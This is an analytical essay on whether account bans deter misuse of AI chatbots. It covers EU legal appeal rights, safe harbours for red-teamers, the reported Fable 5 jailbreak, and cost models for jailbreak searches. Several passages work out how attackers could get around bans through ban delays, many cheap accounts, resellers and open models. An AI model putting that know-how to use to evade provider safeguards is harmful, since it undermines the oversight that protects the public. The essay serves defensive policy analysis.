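Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the rights of a suspended user depend on the type of online service. A hosting service, which stores information for its users, must give reasons when it suspends someone over content that is illegal or breaks its terms. An online platform, which also spreads users' content to the public, must give suspended users at least six months to complain free of charge, and it can't leave the decision entirely to an automated system. Users can also take the dispute with the platform to an independent body, but its decision isn't binding.

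These definitions suit Facebook better than a chatbot. ChatGPT stores conversations, but they don't reach the public unless the user shares them. A shared link or a custom chatbot in a public catalogue looks more like platform content, so different legal duties might apply to different features of one product.

OpenAI's report for 2025 lists ChatGPT, its search feature and its catalogue of custom chatbots among the services it covers. The report states that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under the DSA's complaint rules, which leaves open whether they include bans over private chats. Anthropic reports only on the parts of Claude.ai that it considers within the DSA's scope.

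In April 2026 the European Commission was considering whether ChatGPT counted as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), because its reported user numbers were above the 45 million threshold. OpenAI has put the search feature's average monthly audience in the EU at about 185.6 million. A spokesman said that language models could fall under the DSA, according to Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026), and PYMNTS quotes him as saying that the Commission must decide case by case.

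That designation would bring duties such as risk assessments and audits. It wouldn't by itself give a banned ChatGPT user the right to an independent appeal, because the DSA applies that right to online platforms, not search engines.

Even a user with a good legal argument may struggle to find a body that will hear it. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies certified under the DSA, hears disputes over suspended accounts, but only those on Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

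The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, applies more clearly to chatbots because their providers process personal data. A user can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them, and the company normally has a month to respond. In principle, the copy can include records of flags as well as conversations, though the company may withhold some of it to protect trade secrets or other people's rights. Nextfav made such a request to find out why OpenAI had closed their account, and was still looking for the reason when they wrote their post.

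The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law allows such a decision, for example because a contract requires it, the person can usually ask for human review and contest the result.

One uncertainty in applying this rule to a ban is whether losing a chatbot is significant enough. It probably isn't for a person who used it to plan holidays, but it might be for a freelancer whose income depended on it. In 2024 the Amsterdam District Court found that the social network X had broken the rule by automatically reducing the visibility of an account that its owner used professionally. A full ban is harsher, although a freelancer can switch chatbots more easily than a public figure can move an audience.

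It is also uncertain whether the decision was really automated. If a person at OpenAI reviewed the violations, the rule may not apply, unless that person merely approved whatever the system recommended. The one-minute rejections discussed on a forum would therefore matter in court.

### Protection for safety researchers

Outside researchers who test a chatbot's safeguards have to send the kind of messages that get accounts banned. This is a problem even for research on false positives. Suppose a researcher sends 1,000 legitimate biology questions to measure how often a classifier wrongly flags them. If it flags 5%, the researcher will collect about 50 flags. Under the hypothetical limit of three flags a month used earlier, the provider would review the account after about 60 questions.

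*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes two kinds of protection for researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect their accounts from suspension. The technical safe harbour matters more day to day, because a researcher is much more likely to lose an account than to be taken to court.

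Attackers could falsely claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let independent organisations, such as universities, help decide who qualifies, or else commit to a fair and transparent appeals process. If the company alone chose the researchers, it could favour those unlikely to embarrass it.

A company could also offer a safe harbour without switching off its safeguards. It could keep blocking dangerous answers to an approved researcher but not count the blocks against the account. The researcher could then measure what the safeguards stop. The company would be allowing repeated attempts but conceding little else. Because repeated attempts would also help an attacker, somebody would still have to vet the applicants.

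Bug bounties already give some testers permission to attempt jailbreaks and pay them for successful ones. Anthropic has run its programme through HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside security researchers. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in 2024 and raised the maximum to $25,000 in 2025. In an early trial of Constitutional Classifiers, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that could get GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks, but applicants had to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

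These programmes reward people for finding harmful answers that the safeguards miss. They are much less useful to someone who wants to study harmless requests that are wrongly blocked, or to publish results without the company's approval. An unauthorised researcher who does that work on an ordinary account risks the same ban as any other user, and would have to explain 1,000 suspicious questions on the same appeal form.

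## Do account penalties stop people who keep trying?

Account penalties probably discourage most casual users, but they work less well against people who can easily get another account. A banned novelist could lose two years of drafts in ChatGPT, while somebody who opened an account this morning to look for jailbreaks would lose only what they paid for it.

Providers don't claim that bans can stop a determined attacker. Their argument is that bans make a long search for jailbreaks more expensive.

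### The case for making jailbreaks expensive

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on June 12, 2026, says the company suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks and expects people to find universal ones eventually. Anthropic therefore tries to make each jailbreak either narrow, unlocking little, or "very expensive to produce". It then has to detect successful attacks quickly through monitoring and shut them down. It keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks, and admits that this policy has hurt it with customers.

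OpenAI reasons similarly about cyberattacks, which may take an AI agent dozens or hundreds of steps. If each step requires a separate jailbreak, OpenAI expects the model to perform worse and the attacker's cost to rise exponentially.

Whether account penalties stop a persistent attacker depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose an attack takes 100 steps and the attacker gets past the safeguards 90% of the time at each one. The chance of completing all 100 without a failure is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. But an attacker who can freely retry each failed step needs only about 111 attempts on average, 11 more than if every step had worked the first time.

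Bans limit an attacker's retries. If the provider bans an account immediately after the third failure and the attacker has to start again, the chance of finishing on any one account is about one in 600. If the attacker can continue the unfinished work on another account, four or five accounts will usually be enough. The providers' argument therefore holds only if a ban does more than force the attacker to get a new login.

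### How a reported bypass took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers got past the model's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government reacted to the jailbreak three days after the model's release, much more strongly than Anthropic thought it should.

After learning of their report, the government imposed export controls on June 12. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

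Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but others can check it by running those models. The company also warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

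Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the result "a fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

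Anthropic dealt with the problem through a classifier, and a ban probably couldn't have done the same. Bans are more useful against people searching for a jailbreak than against people using a known one. Banning the person who finds a jailbreak doesn't stop others from using it, and once the technique circulates, someone with a clean account may need only one or two attempts, which might not be enough to trigger a penalty.

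The draft severity scale that Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others partly reflects this difference. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can obtain it

A jailbreak that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low on the third criterion, and each retry gives the provider another chance to flag the account. A jailbreak that is widely available and works on the first try scores high on the last two criteria, and an account's history does little to protect against it.

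### How many accounts would a search use up?

Here is an illustrative calculation. Suppose a classifier flags each attempt with probability 0.8, close to the recall of OpenAI's cybersecurity monitor on its hard test set, and the provider bans an account at its third flag. An account then lasts for this many attempts on average:

3 ÷ 0.8 = 3.75

If finding a universal jailbreak takes 10,000 attempts, the search uses up about 2,700 accounts:

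10,000 ÷ 3.75 ≈ 2,667

At a hypothetical $20 per account, that would cost about $53,000. Most hobbyists would give up long before spending that much, but a criminal group or a government might consider it cheap.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the classifier flagged only 10% of attempts, an account would last for 30 attempts and the search would need about 333 accounts. Raising the limit from three flags to 30 would protect many innocent users, but it would also reduce the number of accounts the search needs from 2,667 to 267.

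Delay makes an even bigger difference. Suppose the attacker makes 500 attempts a day and can continue between the third flag and the ban.

| Delay before the ban | Attempts per account | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 | 2,667 |
| One hour | 25 | 407 |
| One day | 504 | 20 |
| One week | 3,504 | 3 |

The classifier would still block most of these attempts, but the search could continue. A one-day delay would reduce the number of accounts by more than 99%.

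This is awkward for anyone who wants a person to review each case before a ban, as I think most innocent users would.

A provider can get most of the benefits of acting quickly and reviewing carefully by restricting the account at once and deciding on a ban later. For example, it could block all the account's cybersecurity requests until a reviewer has read the flagged conversations. An innocent security tester would lose a day of help with that work but keep the account.

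### New accounts and resold access

The calculation also assumes that accounts are hard to replace, which isn't true for some attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes commercial resellers that spread their traffic over large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts, over seven times as many as the imaginary search would use up.

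Such accounts can also be used heavily before they disappear. According to a news story on the website of 93.5 The Lloyd, a radio station, Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 by operators it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. At the peak, over 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. The operators allegedly wanted to copy Claude's abilities. This can involve ordinary-looking questions, so these accounts may have lasted longer than ones used for obvious jailbreak attempts.

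Resale also means that a ban falls on the reseller rather than the customer. The customer sends a prompt to the reseller, which passes it to Anthropic through one of its own accounts and returns the answer. If Anthropic bans that account, the reseller has to replace it, and the customer may not notice. The account also carries other people's traffic, so its record reveals little about any one person.

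A reseller can spread its losses over many customers. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* examines one service that accidentally revealed it had 881 users, 872 of them active. If a service of that size lost 100 accounts that cost $20 each, it could recover the money by charging each active customer about $2.30 more.

Okta also found a second service that offered subscriptions below the market price. A reseller that obtains its accounts by fraud may pay almost nothing for them, so it could keep its prices low even if Anthropic banned many of the accounts.

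People can also get a second account without a reseller, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did.

### Identity checks

Providers can make accounts harder to replace by tying them to real people. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* preserves two versions of Anthropic's help page on identity checks. Anthropic may ask for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie when a user wants certain capabilities or as part of its safety and integrity checks. It accepts only the physical document, not a scan or a digital ID. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can consult them when needed, such as to review an appeal.

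If every account needed a different person's ID, the imaginary search would require about 2,700 people's documents instead of 2,700 email addresses. This would be a much greater obstacle than a $20 fee. Checking IDs would also let Anthropic recognise somebody it had already banned, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it compares new IDs with those of banned users.

Anthropic asks only some users for ID, and a person who passes the check can let somebody else use the account. A reseller could therefore still pay people to verify accounts, but would need to keep finding new people as Anthropic banned the old ones.

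Stronger identity checks also make wrongful bans worse, because a ban tied to a person instead of an account is harder for anyone to escape, including innocent users. Providers that link bans to identities therefore have a greater duty to decide appeals correctly.

### Charges for refused requests

Anthropic has also started charging for some failed attempts. In June 2026, its developer guide *Refusals and fallback* said that requests refused before any output would be free and wouldn't count towards the customer's rate limit, the cap on how much they can send in a given time. An automated search for jailbreaks could therefore be refused thousands of times without being charged.

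By September, Anthropic counted all refused requests towards the rate limit and charged for those that its classifiers stopped over biology, frontier AI development or attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It said the charges were meant "to disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". The same billing rule applies to fallbacks from Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so a customer whose biology request falls back pays for both the refused attempt and the substitute answer.

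Anthropic doesn't charge for cybersecurity refusals that arrive before any output. It does charge for them in three other categories, which it chose because its classifiers rarely flag harmless requests there. That seems fair, since customers shouldn't pay for the provider's mistakes. But cybersecurity is the field in which the Amazon researchers found their bypass.

The charges are probably too small to stop a serious attacker who sends short prompts. Providers bill by the token, a fragment of text that is often a few letters long. Suppose a search makes 10,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens each, the classifiers refuse 8,000 of them, and input costs $10 per million tokens (an invented price):

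8,000 × 1,000 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $80

That is tiny compared with the $53,000 for accounts in the earlier calculation. With prompts of 100,000 tokens, the refusals would cost $8,000, and an automated search with millions of attempts could cost far more. A virologist who got five mistaken refusals a day on short questions would lose about five cents. The charges are low enough for innocent users to tolerate, but this also means they mainly discourage very large searches.

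### What have real attackers done?

Providers' threat reports show that they find and ban dangerous users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic banned the accounts in every case, strengthened its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies.

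A report like this can't show how many people Anthropic missed, because it includes only the operations Anthropic found. Banning the accounts in every case also doesn't show that the people behind them stopped, since they may have come back under other names or moved to another company's model.

Only one of the cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and it concerned distillation. This is encouraging, since attackers would presumably want the most capable model. But Fable 5 was publicly available for only about 65 of the roughly 270 days the report covers, and investigations take time, so the next report will be a better test.

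The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on November 24 that AI-assisted attacks had risen since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Both options weaken account penalties, because bans fall on the reseller's accounts, and a person who runs an open model on their own computer has no account to ban.

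The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also says that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to a model. A developer therefore can't apply them universally after publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make it up.

The NCSC's finding doesn't show that bans are useless, though. If bans push attackers from a leading model to a weaker open one, the attackers may do less damage or need more time. But they may have chosen open models because they are cheap, in which case the bans had little effect on that choice. How much a ban achieves depends partly on how much better the provider's model is than the best alternative, and that advantage can shrink through no fault of the provider.

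The frameworks are already common. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch found them running on 8,105 internet-connected computers. Some may belong to legitimate testers, since the frameworks began as tools for authorised security testing. The NCSC advises organisations under attack to slow account creation, limit requests per account and restrict sign-ups from disposable email services. AI providers could use the same measures to make banned accounts harder to replace.

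### Do outside tests include bans?

UK AISI found broad cybersecurity jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, using privileged access that ordinary attackers wouldn't have. OpenAI doesn't mention account bans in its descriptions of this work or of the tests by four private companies. The companies' testers used a special connection that mirrored the product's behaviour, and they could see the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' decisions as they worked.

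OpenAI probably switched off bans for its testers, because it wanted them to find as many weaknesses as possible, and a tester who lost access after three flags could hardly spend a month looking. Anthropic also reports that government, private and internal teams tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak, but it doesn't say whether their accounts could be penalised.

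These tests are therefore good at finding holes in the safeguards but can't measure how much protection bans add. They may make a real attack look easier than it is, because an ordinary attacker would have less information and might lose several accounts. The tests can't establish the size of this difference, and bans might hardly affect an attacker with thousands of accounts.

OpenAI could get a first estimate without another test by applying its real penalty rules to the flags from an earlier exercise and calculating when each tester would have lost access. If a team raised 400 flags before finding its first universal jailbreak, it would have lost 133 accounts under a limit of three flags per account. But real attackers would become more cautious after a ban, so a second exercise should leave the penalties on and give the testers a fixed budget for new accounts. OpenAI could then report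 how much money and time they spent on each jailbreak.

### How could a provider measure deterrence?

The most useful figures would be the share of banned people who return and how soon they do. Ban totals can't provide these because they count accounts, not people.

A provider can't simply count the returning users it catches, since the most careful ones will escape. But it can estimate the number it misses by comparing two detection methods. Suppose it bans 10,000 people. One method links 400 of them to new accounts, another links 300, and 120 people appear on both lists. The second method has found 120 of the first method's 400, or 30%. If it also finds 30% of everyone who returns, the total is:

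300 ÷ 0.3 = 1,000

An estimated 10% of the banned people have returned, although the two methods together found only 580 of those who did. If both methods tend to catch the same careless people, the true number is higher.

A low return rate wouldn't prove that bans deter anyone, because some people would have lost interest anyway. For minor violations, a provider could test whether warnings deter people by immediately warning a random half of the accounts that reach a low threshold and only monitoring the rest. If 30% of unwarned users and 20% of warned users tried again within a month, about 290 accounts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running this experiment on people who seemed to be planning an attack would be irresponsible.

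The provider should also publish how much time passes between a flag and the resulting ban, and how many more jailbreak attempts the user makes in that time.
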